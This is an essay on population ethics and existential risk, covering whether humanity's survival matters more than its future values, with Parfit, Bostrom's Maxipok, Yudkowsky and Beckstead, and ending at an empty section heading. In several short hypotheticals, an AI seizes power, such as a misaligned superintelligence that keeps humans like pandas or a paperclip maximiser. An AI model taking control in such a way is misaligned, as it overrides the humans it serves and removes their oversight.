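# Survival before values: the expected-value argument for putting the continuation of humanity's lineage first

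## The claim that survival comes first, and the concepts behind it

The survival-first view is the position in moral philosophy that ensuring humanity's lineage continues matters far more than shaping the values our descendants will have. The argument for it is essentially a calculation of expected value. The future could contain vastly more lives than the past and present together, and none of those lives can happen if the lineage ends, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction appears to be worth more than almost anything else a person could do. The main rival is the value-focused view, that the values governing the future matter at least as much as survival, because a civilisation that lasts a billion years under a cruel regime might be worth very little, or be worse than nothing.

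The survival-first view has a strong form and a moderate form. On the strong form, what matters is whether anyone survives, and the survivors' values hardly matter. A surviving civilisation of tyrants would be worth roughly as much as one of saints. On the moderate form, an extra person or pound now does more good if it goes to survival than to improving values, even if some surviving futures would be enormously better than others.

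In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, asked its users about something very close to the moderate form of the claim. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) invited them to vote on whether, on the margin, work to lower the chance of our extinction beats work to raise the value of the futures in which we survive. "On the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no prior preference between the two, and "our" covered all Earth-originating intelligent life. Someone who thinks values matter a great deal could still vote yes, for instance if they think nobody yet knows how to improve them.

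Few authors defend the strong form of this claim. The best-known similar principle is Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. But Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, and he counts a permanently ruined future as a catastrophe even if people live on in it. So values matter under Maxipok, at least when they are bad enough to permanently ruin the future.

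### What has to survive

"Survival" could mean the survival of the species *Homo sapiens*. It could also mean the survival of a civilisation descended from humans, whether its members are biological, copied or engineered. Or it could mean the survival of any conscious minds that originate on Earth, including minds that humans had no part in creating, such as those of another animal species that evolves high intelligence after humans go extinct.

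Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, tests the reading of humanity as a biological species with a thought experiment in which no human organisms remain, but computers run billions of emulated minds originally derived from scans of *Homo sapiens*. Each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many of us would judge this outcome very differently from human extinction as we normally picture it, which suggests that the biological species is the wrong thing to focus on.

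Mogensen offers no single replacement, because he thinks the right definition depends on why a person cares about survival. Someone who wants to conserve existing things of value will look for mental and physical similarity to people now alive, and will exclude descendants who have become radically alien. Strange bodies or minds will not matter to someone who cares about the quality of the values that govern the cosmos. For that person, future beings count as human if we could ratify the steps that led from us to them, especially the changes in values. Mogensen grants that our present values are no doubt mistaken in various ways, but working from them might still be the best chance of a morally good future.

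This last definition makes it hard to compare survival with values, because it includes values in what survival means. A lineage whose values had gone badly wrong would, by definition, not have survived. The survival-first view is an alternative to the value-focused view only if "survival" is defined without reference to values.

Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a thin definition by asking what would be lost from an impartial standpoint. She starts with the extinction of the human species, then narrows this to *premature* extinction, because humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, if only through the heat death of the universe. She also argues that the replacement of our species by another, evolved or artificial, need not be a catastrophe if the newcomers have the two properties that made humans special, intelligence and sentience. They could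 live on other planets. Her resulting definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. An unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss. In a footnote she relaxes the requirement of sentience, since a non-sentient AI might go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which Toby Ord similarly says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. In Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of this school of thought, distinguishes three kinds of extinction. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever. In final extinction, it disappears and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, successors exist but lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have.

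Someone who cares only about the sum of welfare has no reason to mind terminal extinction as such, beyond the deaths it involves. The organisers of the debate week applied this reasoning in their definition of survival, under which conscious artificial minds that had killed every human and gone on to live good lives would count as our survival.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a catastrophe without extinction, in which a misaligned superintelligent AI takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as we conserve giant pandas. If we suppose that Mogensen's emulated minds flourish, they are an example of the opposite, where *Homo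 sapiens* is extinct but no existential catastrophe has occurred. This example only works if "extinction" means the end of our species. If it means the premature end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, extinction is an existential catastrophe by definition.

Because of this distinction, a person could devote a whole career to reducing existential risk and still vote against putting survival first. For example, preventing a permanent world dictatorship counts as existential risk reduction under Maxipok, but the debate-week organisers classed it as raising the value of futures in which we survive. One commenter on the debate-week announcement guessed that an AI takeover typically would not kill nearly everyone, and wrote that his vote depended on whether such a takeover counted as extinction.

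### Better outcomes and uncertain ones

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Mogensen treats outcomes as complete histories of the world, and for the question of survival he compares only histories that share our actual past. The question is therefore whether continuing human history would be better than ending it, not whether human history as a whole, including its wars and plagues, has been worth it.

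According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, and we should bring it about. Twenty people at welfare level 3 (a total of 60) are a better outcome than ten at level 5 (a total of 50). Each additional life worth living improves the outcome by the welfare it contains, however many people already exist. If the potential population is vast and its lives are reasonably good, nearly all the loss from extinction is the welfare of people who would never be born, and the deaths of the billions now living are a small part of it.

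On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so it is not a loss if a happy life never begins. The deaths of people alive at the time still count against extinction, but the absence of later generations does not. Greaves says only that it is less clear what these views imply about the badness of extinction.

Mogensen shows the difficulty by discussing a closely related view, the procreation asymmetry. On this view, adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen denies that the asymmetry implies extinction would be better, even though some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the rest seemingly cannot compensate. Suppose Afryea lives alone at welfare level 5. Adding Beom-seok at level 1 does not make the outcome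 worse, since his life is worth living. Having both at level 4 is better than having them at 5 and 1, because total welfare is higher and equally shared. So having both at 4 is not worse than having Afryea alone at 5, although Afryea has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change, adding Beom-seok, was supposed to be neutral. Neutral additions can apparently cancel bad things, so a few miserable lives need not make the whole future bad. But they can cancel good things too, so a believer in the asymmetry may struggle to show that survival is better than extinction.

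Nobody knows how the future will go, so applying an axiology requires a way to handle uncertainty. The usual way is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of 5 lives saved. Mogensen leaves open whether this is the right way to value a gamble, but the standard argument for survival relies on it.

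### The two factors

Pick a date, say 2100. Either the lineage survives past it or it does not, so the expected value of the future is

P(survival) × (expected value given survival) + P(extinction) × (expected value given extinction).

Now put the zero of the scale at extinction. The second product vanishes, which leaves

expected value of the future = probability of survival × conditional value of the future.

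Setting extinction at zero is a choice of scale and doesn't imply that extinction would be neutral. The conditional value measures how much better or worse things go with us than without us, so anything that would happen either way is part of the baseline. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, calls the two factors Surviving and Flourishing, and thinks Flourishing is much further below its maximum.

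Authors draw the line between the factors in different places. Mogensen includes the risk of extinction after the chosen date in the conditional value. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) takes that risk out, assumes that we cannot affect it, and divides it out as a constant. It also widens "survival" to mean that nothing has happened that all but guarantees a future with a value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On this scale, 100 per cent is the value of a future at the 99.99th centile of one's expectations. The future in which an AI keeps us like pandas therefore counts as a failure to survive, whereas under the literal meaning of extinction it counts as survival with a dismal conditional value.

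The conditional value also depends on which surviving worlds we imagine. Mogensen argues that we should imagine the cause of extinction away as completely as our actual history allows. A pessimist could object that the nearest alternative to a plague that kills everyone is a plague that kills almost everyone, with extinction soon after, so little was at stake. Mogensen replies with an analogy from the philosophy of death. When a young woman steps off the kerb and a bus kills her, we measure her loss against the life she would have had without the crash, not against a few weeks of dying from her injuries. Imagining the cause away in this way tends to raise the conditional value, because it removes many half-ruined worlds from the comparison.

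Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, the probability of survival is 90 per cent and the future's value conditional on survival is 50. The expected value is then 45. Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point brings it to 45.5, while raising the conditional value by one unit brings it to 45.9, so improving the future adds more. Now suppose the probability of survival is 50 per cent and the conditional value is 90. The expected value is again 45, but an extra percentage point of survival brings it to 45.9 and an extra unit of conditional value only to 45.5. Raising either factor by one per cent of itself gives 45.45 in both cases. Neither factor has priority just because the two are multiplied; which one to raise depends on how large each is and how hard it is to raise.

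Many real choices move both at once, sometimes in opposite directions. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of an action into two parts. Write P₀ and V₀ for the probability of avoiding catastrophe and the conditional value if we do nothing useful, and P₁ and V₁ for the same quantities if we act. The total change is

(P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. The paper's example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times through authoritarian control and a loss of moral diversity. If the original conditional value is 100 and other risks are ignored, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−5) = −5. The government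 therefore lowers expected value by 4 points, even though creating it is the right choice under Maxipok.

### What the survival-first view must add

One missing premise is that the conditional value is positive, which Forethought assumes outright. If the conditional value were −20, raising the probability of survival from 90 to 91 per cent would lower the expected value from −18 to −18.2, so survival work would do harm.

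The conditional value must also be large for the future to outweigh the needs of people alive today. Bostrom's astronomical estimates of possible future lives are used to support this. But size alone does not put survival ahead of values. If the future is worth a thousand times more than we thought, an extra percentage point in the chance of survival and a 1 per cent improvement in how the future goes are both worth a thousand times more.

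The strong form can put survival ahead of values only if conditional value varies little between surviving futures. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a related assumption called Dichotomy: whatever we do, almost all possible futures fall into two clusters, one near zero value and the other at some high value. Given Dichotomy, Maxipok follows if we can shift probability between the clusters and differences within each cluster are small. The strong form doesn't follow, because many surviving civilisations may be in the low cluster. It would need nearly every surviving civilisation to end up in the high cluster, or at least at about the same value. The paper finds such convergence implausible, partly because an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care.

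Someone who puts survival first could instead accept that surviving futures differ widely, but argue that we cannot change which one we get because any influence we have on values eventually disappears. This would justify working on survival, but it would show only that we can't control values in the long run, not that they hardly matter.

The moderate form needs weaker assumptions. It requires only that a given amount of effort raise expected value more by improving the chance of survival than by improving values. This could be true even if values vary widely and we have some power over them. It is hard to check in practice because the same work may serve both ends. Another commenter on the debate-week statement compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because it could make your life much worse if you survive.

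## Parfit to Bostrom: how survival came to dominate the calculation, 1984–2013

The modern argument for putting survival first begins with a comparison in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to consider three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He expected most people to disagree, since the first war accounts for nearly all the deaths. The world had almost five billion people when he wrote, so the first war would kill about 4.7 billion and the second only about 50 million more.

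His reason was the length of the future that the second war would end and the first would only interrupt. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history took a single day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

The comparison assumes that the survivors of the first war would rebuild. If they lived in small bands for a few generations and then died out, the two wars would be much closer in value, and most of the loss would fall in the first gap. The comparison also assumes that the rest of history would be worth having. Parfit did not argue for either assumption in this passage.

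Parfit named two groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would, because destroying mankind would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. So would people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": science, art, and progress towards a just world community. They would agree because destroying mankind would prevent the highest achievements in these areas, which would have come in later centuries. Parfit thought the most progress might be made in non-religious ethics, which few people had studied systematically before about 1960.

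Both groups can still think that the survivors' values matter. A civilisation that lasted a billion years without any interest in science, art or justice would have almost nothing that believers in ideal goods value, and a utilitarian would consider a miserable one worse than extinction. Parfit himself was not a total utilitarian. Total utilitarianism implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and rejected it. In the same chapter he admitted that he had not yet found a theory that avoids this conclusion and solves the related puzzles about future people, so he asserted his view of extinction without an accepted theory of population to derive it from.

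### The comparison put to the public

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left the kind of catastrophe open, and lowered the first catastrophe's death toll from 99 to 80 per cent to make humanity's recovery more plausible. The lower toll should have made Parfit's own answer easier to give, because the first gap now contains four times as many deaths as the second, compared with 99 times as many in his version.

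The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. In the control version, 83 per cent ranked no catastrophe as best and the death of everyone as worst. Only these participants then judged which gap was greater. Most chose the first, as Parfit had guessed, and 23 per cent (50 of 213) chose the second.

The other four versions were designed to find out why. One replaced people with zebras. In another, the catastrophes made 80 or 100 per cent of people sterile instead of killing them. A third kept the original deaths but reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could have a long future after a partial catastrophe but none after extinction. The fourth described that future as a utopia, in which humanity lives on for a very long time with no war, crime or depression, and people are much happier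 than today.

Schubert and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They ran only the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the second gap was greater.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
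|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that people usually focus on the victims of the catastrophe. When the victims are animals, or when nobody is killed, more participants think about what extinction would end. The evidence on sterilisation is weaker, because the American result did not differ significantly from the control. The reminder had a clear effect in both countries, so many people seem to ignore the long term in their first answer. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to give Parfit's answer, which could mean that deliberation favours it.

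The utopia version raised the share further, from 50 to 77 per cent in Britain, and Schubert and colleagues concluded that people care about the quality of the future as well as its existence. That is probably right, but some of the rise may come from greater certainty about recovery. Participants given the utopia version read that humanity recovers to its original size after the 80 per cent catastrophe, whereas those given the reminder read only that recovery was possible.

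None of the versions described survival into a long and miserable future. Such a version would have distinguished the strong survival-first view from its rivals much more clearly, because only someone who thinks the survivors' values hardly matter would still find extinction uniquely bad. The closest evidence comes from a preliminary study of 183 Americans, in which people who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction to be worse (the correlation was 0.51, which is strong for survey answers of this kind).

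Thinking that extinction would be bad doesn't lead people to put preventing it first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample called extinction within a century a bad outcome. Yet when Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and said it would have to be 30 per cent for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

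These thresholds are very high for anyone who multiplies stakes by probabilities. Coleman and colleagues therefore gave participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected-value reasoning, including the idea that an unlikely risk can deserve priority if the stakes are large enough. The lesson did not change their priorities. Nick Bostrom applied the same idea to extinction in three papers between 2002 and 2013.

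### A wider category than extinction

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) began with a broader class of disasters than Parfit's. He included both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He sorted these disasters into four types, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

A bang is a relatively sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", a society of people with minds, bodies and lifespans greatly enhanced by technology. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow range of what is possible and desirable. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone copies a human mind into a computer, and the copy improves itself until it can run the world to suit its own preferences. He noted that such a world could be worse than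 worthless. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly evolves until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a tiny degree.

Parfit's first war might belong on this list. Bostrom pointed out that a collapsed civilisation might never regain modern technology, because we may already have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. If the surviving 1 per cent never recovered, the war would be a crunch, an existential catastrophe in which humanity survives. Much of the loss that Parfit assigned to the second gap would then already have occurred in the first.

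This scheme depends on value judgements throughout. Bostrom conceded that we can't tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. Even the definition of a bang implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it were worse, he wrote, a collective decision to stop having children should not count as a disaster.

The same paper introduced Maxipok. Bostrom justified it by arguing that an existential disaster has such enormous negative utility that reducing the risk should dominate when we act out of concern for humankind as a whole. A year later he quantified that loss.

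### The calculation of 2003

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the energy of stars that shine on empty space. An advanced civilisation could use this energy to support lives, so every year before anyone does so has a cost. To estimate the cost, he took the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars. Computers the size of planets, built with advanced nanotechnology, might draw enough power from each star for 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. Simulating enough of an environment to give that mind ordinary human experiences would not take much more. So the number of minds that could exist at one time is

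10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind = 10³⁸ minds.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Bostrom also gave an estimate that counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a computer could run a conscious mind. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean about 10¹⁴ fewer lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but his conclusion requires only that the numbers be huge.

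Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than colonising space sooner. Even on the biological estimate, bringing colonisation forward by one second would add a hundred trillion lives, far more than any charity could hope to save. But we can realistically change the date only by years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years, and an existential catastrophe would forfeit all of that time. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

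A figure like this follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a colonised supercluster would last a billion years and support lives at a constant rate. A delay of ten million years then removes one hundredth of the total. Cutting the risk of never colonising by one percentage point adds one hundredth of the total in expectation, so the two roughly balance. If the supercluster would last ten billion years, the same cut would offset a delay of a hundred million years. With the billion-year lifetime, a programme that brought colonisation forward by ten years would add only one part in a hundred million, and reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point would do just as much good.

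Bostrom wrote that standard utilitarians should therefore make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", a phrase that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes at the start of its case against Maxipok. He thought many non-utilitarians should agree. Someone who also values relationships, character or beauty reaches the same conclusion, provided that an extra good life does not count for less because many others exist or because it comes later. The conclusion would still hold if these two conditions were weakened somewhat.

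### The person-affecting version

Bostrom then considered utilitarians with a person-affecting view. They would leave the 10³⁸ lives out of the calculation, because those people would otherwise never exist. Their conclusion depends on whether anyone now alive could live long enough to benefit from colonisation.

If nobody alive in 2003 could live long enough to benefit from space colonization, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life in total. Bostrom put this immense loss in the same broad range as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but not more important than everything else, and where a person should direct their efforts would depend on where they could contribute most.

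Now suppose there is a real chance that a breakthrough in life extension will let some people alive today survive to share in the resources of the stars. They could gain so much that extinction would again be a vast loss. Delay would be too, because people die of old age while they wait. When speed conflicts with safety, a total utilitarian should always choose safety. A person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone against the risk that existing people die before the technology arrives.

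Bostrom had noticed a version of this problem a year earlier. He wrote that if "desirable" refers specially to people now alive, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now could count as an existential disaster, because almost all of them would die before it happened. He left the matter open, calling it "a profound axiological problem".

### Where values drop out

In Bostrom's 2003 argument, values don't affect the comparison between speed and safety. If N is the number of lives in a colonised future and w is their average welfare, that future is worth N × w. A delay takes away a fraction of N × w and a reduction in risk adds a fraction of it, so N × w cancels when the two are compared. Bostrom therefore only had to assume that w is above zero to conclude that safety beats speed.

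Bostrom stated this assumption openly and called it a weak one. He argued that people commonly suppose even present lives are worth living, and that any civilisation advanced enough to colonise the supercluster would probably be able to provide at least the minimal conditions for a good life. The second reason concerns only what such a civilisation could do, and whether it would do so depends on what its members or rulers want. A colonising power could have this ability and still run billions of simulated minds in misery because they were useful to it.

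Even if w is positive, its size matters once we can do something besides speeding up technology and making it safer. Doubling w would double the value of the future, as would raising the probability of survival from 50 to 100 per cent. Bostrom's argument did not consider efforts to raise w, and ten years later Nick Beckstead criticised this way of thinking for that omission.

Bostrom's count of minds rests on a similar hidden assumption, that whoever controls the available computing power would use it to run human-like minds. He treated a simulated mind as equal to a biological one as long as its experiences are like ours, a reasonable view that many utilitarians would share. His figure of 10³⁸ is the number of such minds that the computing power could run, but the colonisers might prefer to use it for calculations that nobody experiences. N, like w, therefore depends on the colonisers' values,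 and the true number of lives might be a minute fraction of the estimate, or zero.

The 2003 paper is ambiguous about whether it supports the strong form of the survival-first view. Its abstract equates safety with the probability that colonisation will eventually occur, and on that reading colonisation by tyrants would be a success. But the argument is about existential risk in Bostrom's wide sense, so colonisation by tyrants might instead be one of the disasters to avoid. His 2013 paper makes it much clearer that he meant the second reading.

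### The classification of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised the definition of existential risk. Extinction now had to be premature to count, and any other catastrophe had to destroy the potential for *desirable* development. He also replaced bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four classes based on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the greatest achievable.

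In the first class, human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and doesn't recover. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently destroy them.

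Bostrom differs most clearly from a pure survival-first view in his class of flawed realisation. One of his examples is a civilisation of machines that replace biological humans but have no conscious experience. It might be rich and immensely capable, yet arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He also included a future with a vast amount of experience but minds far less happy than they could have been, and one with vast numbers of happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient of value. Bostrom was prepared to call even this last future, which has survival, consciousness and happiness, an existential catastrophe if the shortfall was drastic and permanent.

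### A minute reduction in risk

To show how much is at stake, Bostrom returned to Parfit's billion years. If the Earth could sustain a billion people for a billion years, and each lived for about a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. This deliberately low estimate ignores both space travel and simulated minds. Now suppose that someone reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

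10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred times the value of a million lives.

Bostrom's larger estimates make far smaller reductions in existential risk look worthwhile. He gave a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans spread through the accessible universe, and one of 10⁵⁴ years, or about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, for minds running on computers. He wrote that even if the second estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰ lives (10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰), which is ten billion times larger than the result he stated.

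Bostrom cautiously wrote that one might argue that the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than any ordinary good, such as the direct benefit of saving a billion lives. Later critics have asked whether such tiny probabilities should be taken at face value, and whether other dangers would soon destroy the future that a single reduction in risk had protected.

These numbers are also hard to apply to all four classes of catastrophe. They fit extinction well, because extinction means that 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² people never live. But in a flawed realisation, 10⁵² people could live and all be wretched, so a count of missing lives wouldn't measure the loss. One could treat such a future as worth roughly zero, since the definition requires a drastic loss, and then it would be about as bad as extinction. But if the future is worse than nothing, a total utilitarian has to say that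 it is worse than extinction.

### What Maxipok asks for

In 2013 Bostrom worded his rule as "maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning an outcome without existential catastrophe. He wrote that it could be only a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral ends, and he recommended it for deciding where limited altruism will do the most good.

Bostrom distinguished maxipok, the rule of making doom less likely, from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. We can never rule out extinction completely, so the worst outcome of every action includes it. Under maximin, we should therefore do whatever is best assuming we are doomed, which Bostrom took to mean partying as if there were no tomorrow.

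Maxipok sorts outcomes only into catastrophes and everything else. It treats extinction and a permanent hell as equal failures, although a total utilitarian would think the hell much worse. It also counts a merely acceptable future as a success, just like a magnificent one, and *Beyond Existential Risk* criticizes Maxipok largely for neglecting differences of this kind.

But counting permanent tyranny as a catastrophe alongside extinction, as Bostrom did, can change what we should do. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and the chance of a permanent, ruinous tyranny is 5 per cent, which leaves an 85 per cent chance of an OK outcome. A proposed system of global surveillance would lower the chance of extinction to 8 per cent but raise the chance of tyranny to 9 per cent. Someone who holds the strong form of the survival-first view should support the system, because the chance that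 humanity survives rises from 90 to 92 per cent. Maxipok counts against it, because the chance of an OK outcome falls to 83 per cent.

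## First objections: values also change the total, 2009–2018

Between 2009 and 2018 several writers objected that Bostrom's calculation gave too little weight to the values of whoever controls the future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, made the most sweeping version of this objection in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals).

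He would welcome descendants unlike us, even a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and he thought the future would look like that if things went well. But a taste for variety, strangeness and other kinds of mind is itself a human value. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would not share it, and would turn everything within reach into paperclips.

### One missing value

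Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever, throughout all the space it can reach. Another imagined mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also imagines a machine that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, though he admits he doesn't know whether this is possible.

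Each of these minds has nearly all of our values, and Yudkowsky thought each would create a future worth close to nothing. "A single blow and all value shatters," he wrote, but he added that only some blows would do this. In *In Praise of Boredom* he imagined a list of the values whose individual loss would remove most of the future's expected value, and put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top. He thought we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just the few values on that list.

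Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent mind need not find endless repetition pointless, because intelligence helps a mind get what it wants but doesn't make it want novelty. Suppose a mind has a million hours to fill and no dislike of repetition. It might try different experiences for a thousand hours, then repeat the best one for the other 999,000, since more searching would only take time away from the best experience so far. He saw our craving for constant novelty as a particular algorithm that humans happened to evolve.

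One reader objected that this holds only for a single AI without rivals. Spiders and sea urchins seem untroubled by monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it, perhaps because animals that live long in changing environments have to keep learning. Competition between future minds might preserve boredom for the same reason. But competition rewards exploration only as far as it is useful, so a mind that explored when that helped, and otherwise repeated itself, could do just as well as one that loved novelty for its own sake.

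### How the parts of value combine

Suppose that four things make a future good, namely consciousness, novelty, contact with reality and sympathy, and score each from 0 to 1. If they contribute separately, with a quarter of the total each, a future that lacks only novelty scores

(1 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75.

If they multiply, it scores

1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0.

Yudkowsky gave no formula, but his claim that losing a single component could destroy all value only works if at least a few components are combined by something close to multiplication. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a much later series of essays, also considers value as a product of factors. Multiplication makes partial losses matter more too. If all four components are at 0.5, their average is 0.5 but their product is about 0.06.

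The boredom example also requires that repeating an experience adds little value. If Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated minds all lived through the same perfect hour, Yudkowsky would consider that hardly better than one mind living through it once.

A total utilitarian who counts only pleasure would reject both assumptions. If an hour in a varied human civilisation contains 5 units of pleasure per mind and an hour of the replayed experience contains 50, then the hedonist must say that the repetitive future is ten times better for the same number of minds. The false discovery is no loss either if it feels as good as a real one. Only one of Yudkowsky's three examples, the machine without experiences, is worthless on this view.

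Even so, the hedonist can't accept the strong form of the survival-first view. Pleasure still needs minds that can feel it, and a universe of paperclips might have none. In the discussion under *Value is Fragile*, one participant guessed that an evolved alien species would probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well get bored, and would be unlikely to have a sense of humour. For an AI that grew out of self-improving code, the participant put the chance of pleasure and pain at medium, and of boredom and humour at low. If that is roughly right, a hedonist could accept a wider range of successors than Yudkowsky could, but would still care a great deal which one we get. Human values might not satisfy the hedonist either, since a civilisation that loves variety gets 5 units of pleasure an hour when it could have 50.

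Bostrom could accept most of Yudkowsky's argument, since Maxipok already implies that we should avoid a permanent universe of paperclips. If value is close to all or nothing, Maxipok's two categories look reasonable. But they leave out changes that make an already good future slightly better.

### Small changes to a long future

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed with Bostrom that the future is potentially enormous and that maximising humanity's long-term potential therefore matters most. But he argued that it does not follow that reducing existential risk is the best thing to do, because other actions might also affect that potential.

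Beckstead described the world's trajectory as something like a collection of graphs, with time along the bottom and measures such as wealth, technology and happiness up the side. Preventing extinction would change the trajectory enormously, while saving a much-loved species of dolphin would change it a little. Many good deeds only make things happen sooner. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have later. But different delegates could easily have written a different US Constitution, and the one they wrote still shapes policy and is hard to amend.

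People in the future could presumably fix most problems we leave them. Beckstead thought they might fail if their values had changed so much that they no longer saw a problem, or if a bad standard had become so entrenched that replacing it wasn't worth the effort.

He granted that preventing extinction would be better than improving social norms in a way that makes the future one millionth better. But that compares the size of two problems, and we also need to know how much we can do about each. Give survival a probability of 90 per cent and call the value of the future, given survival, V. Bostrom's example of a tiny reduction in risk, one millionth of one percentage point, adds 10⁻⁸ × V. Making the future one millionth better adds

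0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × V,

which is 90 times as much, however large V is.

Beckstead therefore rewrote the end of Bostrom's argument. He argued that if humanity's potential matters most, and some of our actions have a non-negligible expected effect on our trajectory, then what we should do depends mainly on those effects. He also pointed out that astronomical waste may mean a lower quality of life instead of a smaller population.

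This makes the argument more plausible but less useful as a guide, because almost anything might change the trajectory. Beckstead thought it somewhat favoured broad work, such as improving education, science, parenting or political institutions, because nobody can predict most lasting changes in advance. He conceded that the effects of broad work are very hard to estimate, and he still considered targeted work on existential risk promising.

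### Bostrom's reply

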